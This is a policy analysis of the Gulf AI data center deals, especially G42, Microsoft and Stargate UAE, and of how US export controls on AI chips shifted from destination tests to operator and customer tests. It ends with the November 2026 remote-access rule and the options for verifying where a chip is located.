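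## How did the Gulf deals divide hosting from operating?

The Gulf deals are the largest attempt so far to put AI chips abroad and have American companies run them. In the UAE, the company that owns the data centers is closely tied to the host state. G42, Microsoft's partner in Kenya, dominates the Emirati data center market. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls it, and he is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, as The Straits Times notes.

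### Microsoft's terms

G42 used to work closely with Chinese companies as well as American ones. In late 2023 it had ties to the genetics company BGI Genomics and owned $100 million of shares in ByteDance, according to Fortune (2023). US intelligence assessed in 2022 that G42 had passed technology to Huawei, and that this technology later helped improve two Chinese missiles. The Financial Times revealed the assessment in October 2025, and G42 called the allegation "false and defamatory", according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). The Biden administration had considered putting G42 on the Entity List, an American export blacklist.

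G42 moved closer to the United States. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined its board, according to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024). By then G42 said it had sold its shares in ByteDance and two Chinese hardware companies. It also removed Chinese equipment from its data centers. A G42 representative valued the equipment at $1.7 to $2 billion, though another admitted that much of it was already old, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment.

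The share sales are less convincing. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the Chinese holdings had moved to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. But removing the hardware probably did more for security than selling the shares, because Huawei's network equipment might have provided a way into G42's servers. Owning part of ByteDance gave G42 a reason to help the company, but it didn't give ByteDance access to those servers.

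Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which Chris Miller expected to become a template for later projects. It sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Despite the agreement's name, its parties are two private companies, which developed it with both governments, according to Pulse 2.0. G42 reportedly may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance, and needs Microsoft's permission to share the technology with other governments or armies. Microsoft also got the right to audit how G42 used the technology, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

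If G42 broke a promise, Microsoft would probably have to act first, but it would have reasons to hesitate because it owns part of G42 and rents data centers from it. A single board seat normally brings information and a vote but no veto. Washington had more direct leverage because it could refuse to license the next shipment of chips. The UAE government was poorly placed to enforce the promises independently, since its national security adviser chairs G42.

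### What American visitors could check

In late 2024 a group of American policy scholars, including the CSIS authors, visited the UAE and toured a data center that G42 and Microsoft shared. The Emirati embassy suggested some of the meetings, which the group was free to decline. Company representatives said the site's security matched normal commercial standards in the United States, and the visitors found no evidence against this.

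G42 also showed them a list of its safeguards. It checks customers against US blacklists, vets those who train frontier models more closely, and reports violations to the US Commerce Department. It had adopted more than 100 controls from a US government security standard. Contractors for the US Defense Department reportedly audited the sites that Microsoft ran.

The authors couldn't tell how well these measures worked because they didn't have the necessary technical details. They also doubted that commercial security is enough against a determined government, which applies equally to data centers in the United States. Visitors on a tour can see guards and locked cabinets, but they can't see whether someone in another office has a password that opens every account.

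They also could not establish how far the UAE's break with China went beyond G42. The state-owned telecoms company e& had agreed in early 2024 to keep working with Huawei, including on data centers. At the time of the CSIS paper, e& also owned 40% of Khazna, the G42 subsidiary that was building three data centers for Microsoft. Their combined planned capacity was 160 megawatts, enough for roughly 80,000 to 90,000 H100s in total, based on CSIS's estimates for each site.

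Microsoft intended the three sites for inference, so a shutdown wouldn't end an American developer's largest training run. A thief could still copy the weights of any model running there.

### The 80/20 split

The deals that President Trump announced in May 2025 were much larger. G42 and American partners would build a 26-square-kilometer campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025) reports that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with 20% going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The two governments left many other terms undisclosed.

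G42's fifth of the quota is large in absolute terms. The US government later approved 35,000 chips for G42, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data center, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). At that rate, G42's 100,000 chips a year would need nearly 290 megawatts, more than the 200 megawatts the campus is due to open with. The full quota of 500,000 chips a year would need about 1.4 gigawatts and would fill the campus in three and a half years.

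The split also refers to who receives the chips, which isn't the same as who runs or uses them. Patel and colleagues expect American hyperscalers to use some of G42's chips, and an American company could rent part of its share to an Emirati ministry. So four-fifths of the chips could go to American companies without American customers getting four-fifths of the computing.

In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centers. AI Spectrum India quotes G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, as promising that what the company builds in the UAE "we will continue to match in the U.S." G42's cloud subsidiary, Core42, is expanding a site in upstate New York to more than 100 megawatts, according to Circuit's *Core42 expands AI business in New York amid growing demand*.

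The roles are reversed in New York, where the Emirati company Core42 operates a site. If the UAE seized an American company's servers in Abu Dhabi, Washington could close that site. Matching investment therefore gives the United States some protection, but only if the Emirati sites in America are valuable enough to make closing them a serious threat.

### Who does what at each project

Stargate UAE is the campus's first large project, a 1-gigawatt cluster expected to cost $30 billion. When the partners announced it in May 2025, they said G42 would build it and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners.

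Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs Humain, the kingdom's main AI company. In May 2025, Humain planned to install 500 megawatts of Nvidia systems and another 500 megawatts of AMD systems over five years, starting with 18,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It also agreed with Amazon on a $5 billion "AI Zone" that would run on Amazon's cloud.

| | Microsoft in the UAE | Stargate UAE | Humain in Saudi Arabia |
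|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Khazna, a G42 subsidiary | G42, through Khazna | Humain, for the sites it develops |
| Chips | Microsoft | Not disclosed, but probably G42 for the first ones | Humain, for the chips licensed to it |
| Operator | Microsoft | OpenAI and Oracle | Humain, with Amazon's platforms in the AI Zone |
| Users | Microsoft's cloud customers | OpenAI, and Emirati agencies and companies that use its models | Some Saudi government services so far |

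It isn't publicly clear who owns the land under Stargate UAE or the chips inside it. The best clue is that Xiao expected the first chips licensed to G42 to supply the project's first 200 megawatts. If he was right, G42 would own chips that American companies run, and those chips might count toward either G42's fifth of the quota or the American share.

Humain holds more of the roles itself than G42 does at Stargate UAE. It was also a newer and less experienced company. Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that American hyperscalers already dominated the Saudi market and that Humain's exact role was still unclear.

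### When the landlord answers to the state

In Abu Dhabi, the official who oversees national security also chairs G42, OpenAI's landlord. An Emirati agency that wanted a listening device near OpenAI's racks might therefore only need G42 to send a different technician, with no police raid or court order. In Portugal, by contrast, an American operator could expect its landlord to call a lawyer if the intelligence service asked for secret access to the servers.

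G42's history makes the risk of spying harder to dismiss. CSIS recounts that the Emirati government and the company DarkMatter spied on journalists and activists for years. After a public scandal in 2019, DarkMatter was dissolved, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. This doesn't show that G42 would spy on its tenants, but it suggests the company could find people with the skills to do it.

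State ownership of the landlord matters most for the risk of secret access, which the operator might never notice. It adds less to the risk of an open seizure, which any host government could carry out, and it doesn't give the landlord OpenAI's or Oracle's passwords.

Supporters of the deals answer that American companies would control most of the computing. Patel and colleagues call fears of chips leaking to China overblown, because American hyperscalers would run or rent most of the capacity. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said someone could simply visit a data center and count the server racks.

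Counting racks is a good way to catch smuggling, but it doesn't show who is renting the chips. Patel and colleagues also want strict identity checks on large customers, though they acknowledge that such checks can fail. The chip manufacturer TSMC, for example, made most of the processors for Huawei's Ascend chips on orders from another company, Sophgo. Software that reports a chip's location could also help, but Patel and colleagues warn that anyone with physical access to the chip can easily fake the signal. The landlord at Stargate UAE would have that access.

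Recommended protections for model weights include limits on how fast data can leave the site, unannounced inspections, background checks and break-in tests led by Americans. An American operator could enforce the data limits by itself, but it would need the landlord's cooperation to vet the guards and maintenance staff.

Supporters also point to what the UAE would lose by betraying its partners. The country hosts American bases, and its sovereign fund Mubadala owned 82% of GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker that supplies the Pentagon. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that the agreements, despite their risks, could align Gulf technology with American goals. These ties are a good reason to doubt that the UAE would openly seize a data center, but they would do less to deter a theft that Abu Dhabi expected to go undetected.

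### Why the Emiratis want to be operators

The UAE wants more from AI than income from hosting data centers. Government strategists told CSIS that they hoped AI would produce 20% of the country's non-oil economic output by 2031. The national AI strategy puts AI's contribution at $91 billion. G42 wanted 10 to 100 times the capacity in its Microsoft agreement. If that was the agreement for three sites totaling 160 megawatts, the goal was between 1.6 and 16 gigawatts.

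A country that only hosts data centers sells land and electricity, while the operator sells the more valuable service. In October 2026 Xiao presented AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). Operating its own cloud would also let the UAE keep sensitive government work away from an American company that might have to obey an order from Washington.

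Emirati officials told CSIS that they understood why the United States restricted its chips, but complained that the rules kept changing. One said that the UAE respected the American system, but that "as a partner we need stability". Another disliked being in the same export category as Pakistan and Yemen. ECFR's *Trump’s AI thaw* reports that when Washington tightened its rules in late 2023, major Gulf projects stopped or slowed, and Chinese companies offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use.

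G42 has tried to depend less on any one supplier by buying from the American chip designers Cerebras and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia. It wants its software to work on all of their chips, so that customers needn't care which ones they use. This helps if Nvidia runs short, but it gives G42 little protection from US export controls, which cover all three companies.

One G42 executive supported letting the United States keep its newest chips to itself for six months before exporting them. That suggests the company cared more about a predictable place in the American system than about leaving it. He also complained that security rules were driving G42's customers to competitors with looser controls, and he wanted Washington to apply the same rules to everyone.

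The Gulf states also hoped that hosting American AI would make the United States more likely to defend them. Semafor quoted Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations calling AI "the mother of all insurance policies". Iran's 2026 strikes cast doubt on this idea, because the American presence that was supposed to protect the region's data centers also helped make them targets.

The Emirati case has two other weaknesses. First, G42 has less staff and experience than an American hyperscaler, and Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists were educated there. Many of the others could leave if the war continues. Second, neighboring countries have reasons to be cautious about G42. A Saudi ministry that moved from Microsoft to G42 would depend on a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser instead of an American operator.

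### What had arrived by December 2026

Chips arrived more slowly than the announcements suggested. Under the Biden administration, Microsoft had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE. Licenses in September 2025 allowed it to add newer chips equivalent to another 60,400 A100s, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft unveils US$15.2bil AI investments in UAE* (2025). That would almost quadruple its capacity there. Microsoft said the chips served models from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers as well as its own.

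G42 and Humain had to wait until November 2025, when the Commerce Department let each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips under strict security and reporting conditions. G42's share of the quota would give it far more, 100,000 a year, and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years.

The license to G42 was nevertheless much larger than Microsoft's. A GB300 is about eight times as fast as an A100 for typical training work, so Microsoft's 60,400 A100 equivalents are about 7,500 GB300s. The published numbers don't show that American companies were getting four-fifths of the chips, but they don't prove that Washington abandoned the 80/20 split either. Other American companies may have received licenses too, and OpenAI and Oracle may end up controlling G42's chips.

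Humain received at least some of its chips in December 2025. G42 had received only a "first batch" of unknown size by July 2026, Just Security reports. Critics questioned why Washington approved the sales. Sheikh Tahnoun had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company that the Trump and Witkoff families founded. Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, denied a link between the stake and the approvals and told Congress that the United States wants to export AI chips.

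Helberg also said in February 2026 that G42 had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a system that would let American officials check whether anyone was using G42's clusters in ways that broke US export rules. Unlike counting racks, the system would show officials some of how the chips are used. But in April, Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reported a State Department statement that described the system as something G42 and its partners were still exploring.

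In July, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allowed Emirati government agencies, eight American companies, G42 and Core42 to receive advanced AI chips without a license. Other Emirati state-owned companies didn't get this approval, so e&, which had kept its ties to Huawei, would still need a license. Saudi Arabia didn't get the same treatment.

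A Just Security article, co-written by two people who worked on the Carnegie data center model, called the change a remarkable victory for the UAE. It argued that Washington had given up the security conditions attached to earlier licenses, including limits on Chinese customers' remote access. The November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies restored part of that protection, because the UAE's approvals don't override such rules.

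On December 8, 2026, Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that the two buildings for the campus's first 200 megawatts were complete. They were just entering commissioning, the testing before normal use, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. At full capacity, they will provide 4% of the planned 5 gigawatts. The 35,000 chips that G42 could buy under its first license would fill only about half of the two buildings.

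In Saudi Arabia, Humain was still planning more than 6 gigawatts of data center capacity and wanted to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, the newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September. A 1-gigawatt AI data center costs tens of billions of dollars including its chips, so that amount would pay for only a small part of the plan.

G42's new approval to buy chips expires on April 6, 2027, unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. To keep it, G42 must become an American company or apply again. Its executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. G42 could also create a new company in the United States.

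An American majority owner could replace G42's managers, and the US government could give that owner orders under US law. But the buildings and most of the staff would still be in Abu Dhabi, under Emirati law. Sheikh Tahnoun might keep a large minority stake, and he would still be national security adviser. The UAE wanted a national company that could run the region's compute, but it may have to sell control of that company to keep buying the chips.

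## Do US export rules go by location, operator or customer?

The Commerce Department can press G42 to become an American company because US export rules now depend on who receives a chip as well as where it goes. When the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chips in October 2022, whether a seller needed a license depended almost entirely on the destination. Shipping Nvidia's best chips to China required a license, but a seller could usually ship the same chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore without one. BIS has since tried tests based on the recipient's headquarters, the operator's record and, since November 2026, the customer who uses the chips over a network.

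### From destinations to headquarters

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) revised the controls a year later, effective November 17, 2023. The revision extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. It also closed the Singapore gap. Since then, sellers have needed a license for any recipient whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, even if the recipient itself is elsewhere (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

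The headquarters test covers companies that a test based on registration would have missed. ByteDance's parent company, for example, is registered in the Cayman Islands but run from Beijing, and several other large Chinese technology companies are also registered offshore but run from Beijing.

In October 2024 BIS added a test of the operator by opening its validated end-user program to data centers. The program already let approved foreign companies receive certain goods without a separate license for each shipment. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), an operator seeking approval might have to give BIS detailed information about its customers and security, and the host government had to promise that the technology would be safe. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a law firm, notes that the operator had to meet these requirements up front. BIS therefore gave approval to operators, but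 could refuse it because of the customers or the host government.

The Biden administration's last and most elaborate attempt was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license for advanced chips almost everywhere and divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies could have bought chips freely, and countries under arms embargoes would have got almost none. Most other countries would each have been limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, or 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power.

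Companies headquartered in the right countries could get around the national caps, but they still faced limits based on location. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe a "universal" approval for companies from the United States and certain allies, which could then build data centers in any country not under an arms embargo. Other companies could apply only for a "national" approval, which covered named places. Even Microsoft or Amazon would have had to keep at least half of its AI compute in the United States, and no more than 7% in any one country outside the allied group.

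The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to start, that it would not enforce the rule. BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", Kharon reported. The announcement left exporters unsure which parts of the older rules had survived. BIS didn't confirm until May 31, 2026 that the 2023 headquarters test still applied worldwide.

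In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the rules for China itself. It began to review, case by case, applications to sell China chips with a total processing performance below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the same month, would give Congress a say over chip sales to China but exempt trusted American companies from licensing for many of their data centers abroad. That would make the operator's nationality matter more than the host country.

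### Why renting escaped the rules

None of these tests, as BIS applied them, covered a company that used a chip without receiving it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a January 2009 legal opinion in which BIS decided that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. BIS repeated this in 2014. An export was a shipment of hardware, software or technical knowledge. If a Malaysian company legally bought Nvidia servers, kept them in Johor and rented them to ByteDance, the rental did not count as an export to a Chinese company.

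This position was sensible in 2009 because it spared American web companies from needing a license every time a foreigner logged in. But it became a large exception once AI developers could do their most important work over a network, and Chinese companies used it openly. Tan (2026) gives several cases in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center for financial and scientific AI. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a type of Blackwell chip. At least 11 state-linked Chinese entities have sought restricted American technology through clouds in other countries.

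The largest developers did the same. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance* cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was getting B200s through a Malaysian cloud company. Alibaba also seems to have relied on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train its most advanced models. TechSpot says this was legal as long as the data center's operator wasn't Chinese and was in a permitted country.

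*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that BIS began mapping these rentals in August 2026, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to them. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites the best estimate of where the chips are, from the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative that Konstantin Pilz founded. The center found that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centers inside the United States and the rest from other countries.

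ByteDance accounts for most of the American share. Pilz and his co-authors expect it to rent the equivalent of 60,000 top Blackwell chips from US cloud companies by the end of 2026. If so, Chinese companies would be renting the equivalent of roughly half a million such chips worldwide. This is a rough estimate, because the authors think the ByteDance figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to 200,000.

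### What is known about Megaspeed

Renting differs from diversion, in which chips reach a buyer or user the law bars from having them. Much of the recent argument over diversion is about Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that US officials suspect of passing on at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The case became a political crisis in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. The board brought him back less than two weeks later.

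The suspicion has led to official action but not, so far, to a public finding that Megaspeed broke the law. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the Justice Department was conducting a criminal investigation. Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List on November 23. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk" that Megaspeed and six other companies in the region were or would become involved in diversion. The listing does not allege that any diversion took place. Even so, Megaspeed now needs a license for any item subject to US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse one.

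Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says it follows all American and local laws, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The listing therefore shows what the US government fears, and the government was late to act. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department had held back the listing for months despite pressure from the Treasury.

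### The November 2026 rule

A week before the listing, the administration had also moved against renting chips. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, on November 19, while the public still had 60 days to comment. BIS did not write the rule. The bureau's press release credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before.

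The central clause is an end-use control, a rule that depends on how an item will be used or for whom. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, now needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant volume" of computing to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Those countries include Russia, Iran and North Korea, but China is the one that matters for AI chips. BIS will decide each application on its merits, so the rule restricts this business without banning it.

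The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. US export law treats a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer", even if the item stays where it is. A data center in Thailand that bought its chips to serve Thai banks must therefore get a license before it starts renting a significant volume to a Chinese AI company. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get the license. This approach let the lawyers keep most of the 2009 opinion, because the license is for the chip's new use and renting out a chip is still not an export.

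Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". The US government can stop the next shipment of chips to a Thai data center, even though it can't send agents inside.

Another clause brings back the destination test. Sellers now need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. They don't need one if the company receiving the chips has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and someone files monthly reports. BIS also warns governments that if they tolerate evasion, it may downgrade their countries in the export system, restrict imports from them or blacklist companies.

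| Clause | Location | Owner or operator | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| License for data centers that serve certain companies | Anywhere outside the United States | Any nationality | Headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau |
| Threshold of 12 million TPP | Linked sites count together | No test | Amount of compute supplied to those companies |
| Exemption for recommender systems | No test | No test | Type of work |
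| License for shipments to five countries | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Exempt if headquarters or ultimate parent is American | No test |
| Penalties for tolerating evasion | Conduct of the host government | Possible blacklisting | No test |

The clauses can give different results for the same building. Suppose a Malaysian company wants to put 5,000 H100s in Johor and rent them to a Japanese carmaker. Its supplier needs a license because of the location. If an American company builds the same data center for the same carmaker, the supplier doesn't need one. If the customer is a Chinese company such as Alibaba, both projects would need a license, even in Portugal or Japan.

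The rule handicaps the five host countries' own industries. A Malaysian cloud company has to wait for a license that an American competitor in Malaysia doesn't need, even if neither has a Chinese customer. BIS has a practical reason for the difference, since it can demand records much more easily from a headquarters in Seattle than from one in Kuala Lumpur. But a minister in Malaysia or Brazil who wants a national operator, for security or income, could fairly see the exemption as a subsidy for American operators.

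### How big is 12 million TPP?

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a "significant" volume as 12 million aggregate TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second at its peak, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Regulators use whichever length gives the highest result. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

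1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data center can supply these customers with 757 H100s without a license. The 758th puts it over the 12 million TPP limit. With B200s, at about 36,000 TPP each, the 334th chip puts it over. Based on Pilz and Heim's estimate of how many H100s a 20-megawatt site can power, 758 H100s need a little under one megawatt.

This threshold is small compared with the known rentals. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells are about seven times the threshold, and Tencent's 15,000 B200s are 45 times. The Chinese developer in the Portuguese example had about 14,400 H100s, or 19 times the threshold.

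A Chinese company can still rent enough chips in one place to train a model that was among the best two years ago. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, which it released in December 2024. It used H800s, a version of the H100 with equal processing speed but slower connections between chips. At the same efficiency, training V3 on 758 H100s would take about five months. Training a leading model of late 2026 on so few chips, however, would take far too long to be useful.

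The rule adds up the compute in "linked data centers" because the limit would mean little if every building counted separately. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites whose network connections let them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. That definition could fit almost any large cloud, because hyperscalers design their regions to work this way. The firm advises companies with several sites to find out whether BIS would count them as one, and to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

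Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which video or product a user sees next, are also exempt because BIS thinks they pose less of a threat. ByteDance's business depends on recommendations, so the exemption may cover much of its computing abroad. But the same chips can train a recommender and a language model on the same day. Since an operator normally can't see the training data, it will often have to rely on what ByteDance says it is training.

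### Objections to the rule

China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the text, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Beijing has carried out such threats before. When Washington extended its export controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies in 2025, China imposed sweeping limits on rare earth exports. The two governments then suspended both measures for a year. Tan notes that China makes 93% of the world's supply of a type of magnet that American weapons need.

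Before the rule, Tan also described an argument for waiting, which is that Washington can cut off rented compute only once. Doing so early would give up a threat that might matter more in a crisis and give Beijing another reason to replace American chips. Supporters of controls reply that the threat weakens every year, because renting has helped China be choosy about the chips it buys. Beijing responded coolly to the offer of H200s, perhaps because Chinese companies could already use better chips in Malaysia. The case-by-case licenses also preserve some of the threat, since BIS can approve a contract now and refuse the next one.

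It is uncertain how much the rule could slow China. Rhodium estimates that with robust enforcement, the compute installed in the United States in 2027 would be 12 times all the compute available to Chinese companies, instead of 6 times. But in that scenario Washington also stops smuggling and withdraws permission to sell H200s, so the limits on renting would account for only part of the change. By 2030 the ratio depends mostly on Chinese factories. It would be 17 times if they expand slowly and 5 times if they do well.

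Operators' more immediate complaints are about the legal standard for "knowledge", which in export law includes having reason to know or being aware of a high probability. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) warns that these standards are relatively untested in export cases, and that a signed statement from the customer is unlikely to satisfy the authorities if there are other warning signs. This is harsh on small cloud companies that can't afford investigators. But a softer standard would reward operators for not asking questions, and operators least want to offend the customers who pay for thousands of chips.

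Morrison Foerster also objects to several statements in the rule about earlier deals. BIS implies that some data centers may have been breaking the law before November by serving Chinese companies. The firm calls this implication contestable, and it is hard to reconcile with the bureau's own opinions from 2009 and 2014, which operators had good reason to rely on.

The rule threatens income that Southeast Asian governments were counting on, because Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years. Those customers may be hard to replace. The rule also extends American authority over buildings in other countries. Tan worries that some of these countries will turn to Chinese chips in response, though China has few to spare for now.

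### The gap on American soil

The rule is supposed to cover data centers "wherever located", but a license is needed only to export a chip or pass it on abroad. Nvidia can therefore sell chips from California to a cloud company in Virginia without one. Tan explains that BIS has few powers over such sales, even if the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. As a result, ByteDance can rent 60,000 Blackwell chips in the United States, at least 180 times the new threshold, without anyone needing an export license, while the same contract in Finland would require one. ByteDance keeps access to all of this compute even though both the location and the operator are American.

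Some people think it is acceptable or even useful for Chinese companies to rent chips in the United States. Section 702 surveillance could tell US intelligence a lot about a Chinese developer that trains its models in Virginia. Tan suspects that this is why Chinese companies prefer to rent elsewhere. Not all of the American rentals support Chinese AI research, either. Some of the chips may serve TikTok's American business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9%.

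The other routes have just become harder. In May 2026 Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to move their rentals to the United States, and in November the administration restricted only foreign data centers. Rhodium describes a scenario in which President Trump adopts a policy of steering China's demand to American hyperscalers. The US lead in compute would then peak at 7 times in 2027 and fall to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. The hyperscalers would earn more and Washington could cut off China's access, but Chinese developers would have much more compute in the meantime.

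Closing the gap probably requires Congress to act. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the legal definition of an export to remote use, so that BIS could regulate cloud services in Ohio as well as in Johor. An earlier version stalled in the Senate, and the House had passed the revised bill by May 2026. Huang told senators on December 3 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them, which gives Congress a good reason to treat the two alike. He also called remote access "a feature" of the previous policy, not a loophole in it, and that is a fair description of the law since 2009.

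### What can anyone check?

A rule about customers depends on how well the operator knows them. The operator bills for the chips assigned to each account, so it can easily count them and multiply by each chip's TPP to see whether the account is over the threshold. Finding out who is behind the account is harder. "Know your customer" checks, which banks have used for decades, involve asking for company documents, comparing names with blacklists and tracing owners up to the ultimate parent. BIS now expects data centers to look for any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

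These checks rely on records that the operator didn't create and often can't verify. Some countries publish the real owners of companies while others keep them secret, and a record that was right when the customer signed may be wrong a year later. Tan cites findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that BIS is already overstretched by checking hardware exports. BIS will depend on operators to do most of the checking and on fines to make them do it properly. One proposal in Congress would raise the maximum civil penalty to four times the value of the transaction.

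Location is easier to test because it involves physics instead of paperwork. A server at a known place sends a random number to the chip, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have gone at most 5 milliseconds each way:

5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometers

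The chip is therefore within 1,000 kilometers of the server. It is usually much closer, since cables bend and routers add delay. Someone cheating can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer without a faster link or a copy of the secret key. Even a radio signal, which travels at nearly the speed of light, would raise the limit only to about 1,500 kilometers.

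If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is not in mainland China, whose nearest point, on the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 kilometers away. But it could be in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, which are all within range. More servers in the region would narrow the area, and a one-millisecond reply would put the chip within 100 kilometers. The host country can also help. Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to send American AI chips on to another country, so its officials might be as interested as American ones if a chip's replies suddenly came from farther away.

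As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would allow advanced chips to be exported only if they had a way to verify their location, and sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had moved without permission. In 2026, the bill's supporters were still urging Congress to pass it. Nvidia has opposed compulsory tracking, but in December 2025 it announced optional software that lets data center operators monitor their chips, including their location.

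Location checks under such a law might have shown much earlier whether Megaspeed's chips were where they should have been. They would have shown nothing unusual about INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells, which were in Indonesia, in the data center they were bought for, even though the people using them were in Shanghai.
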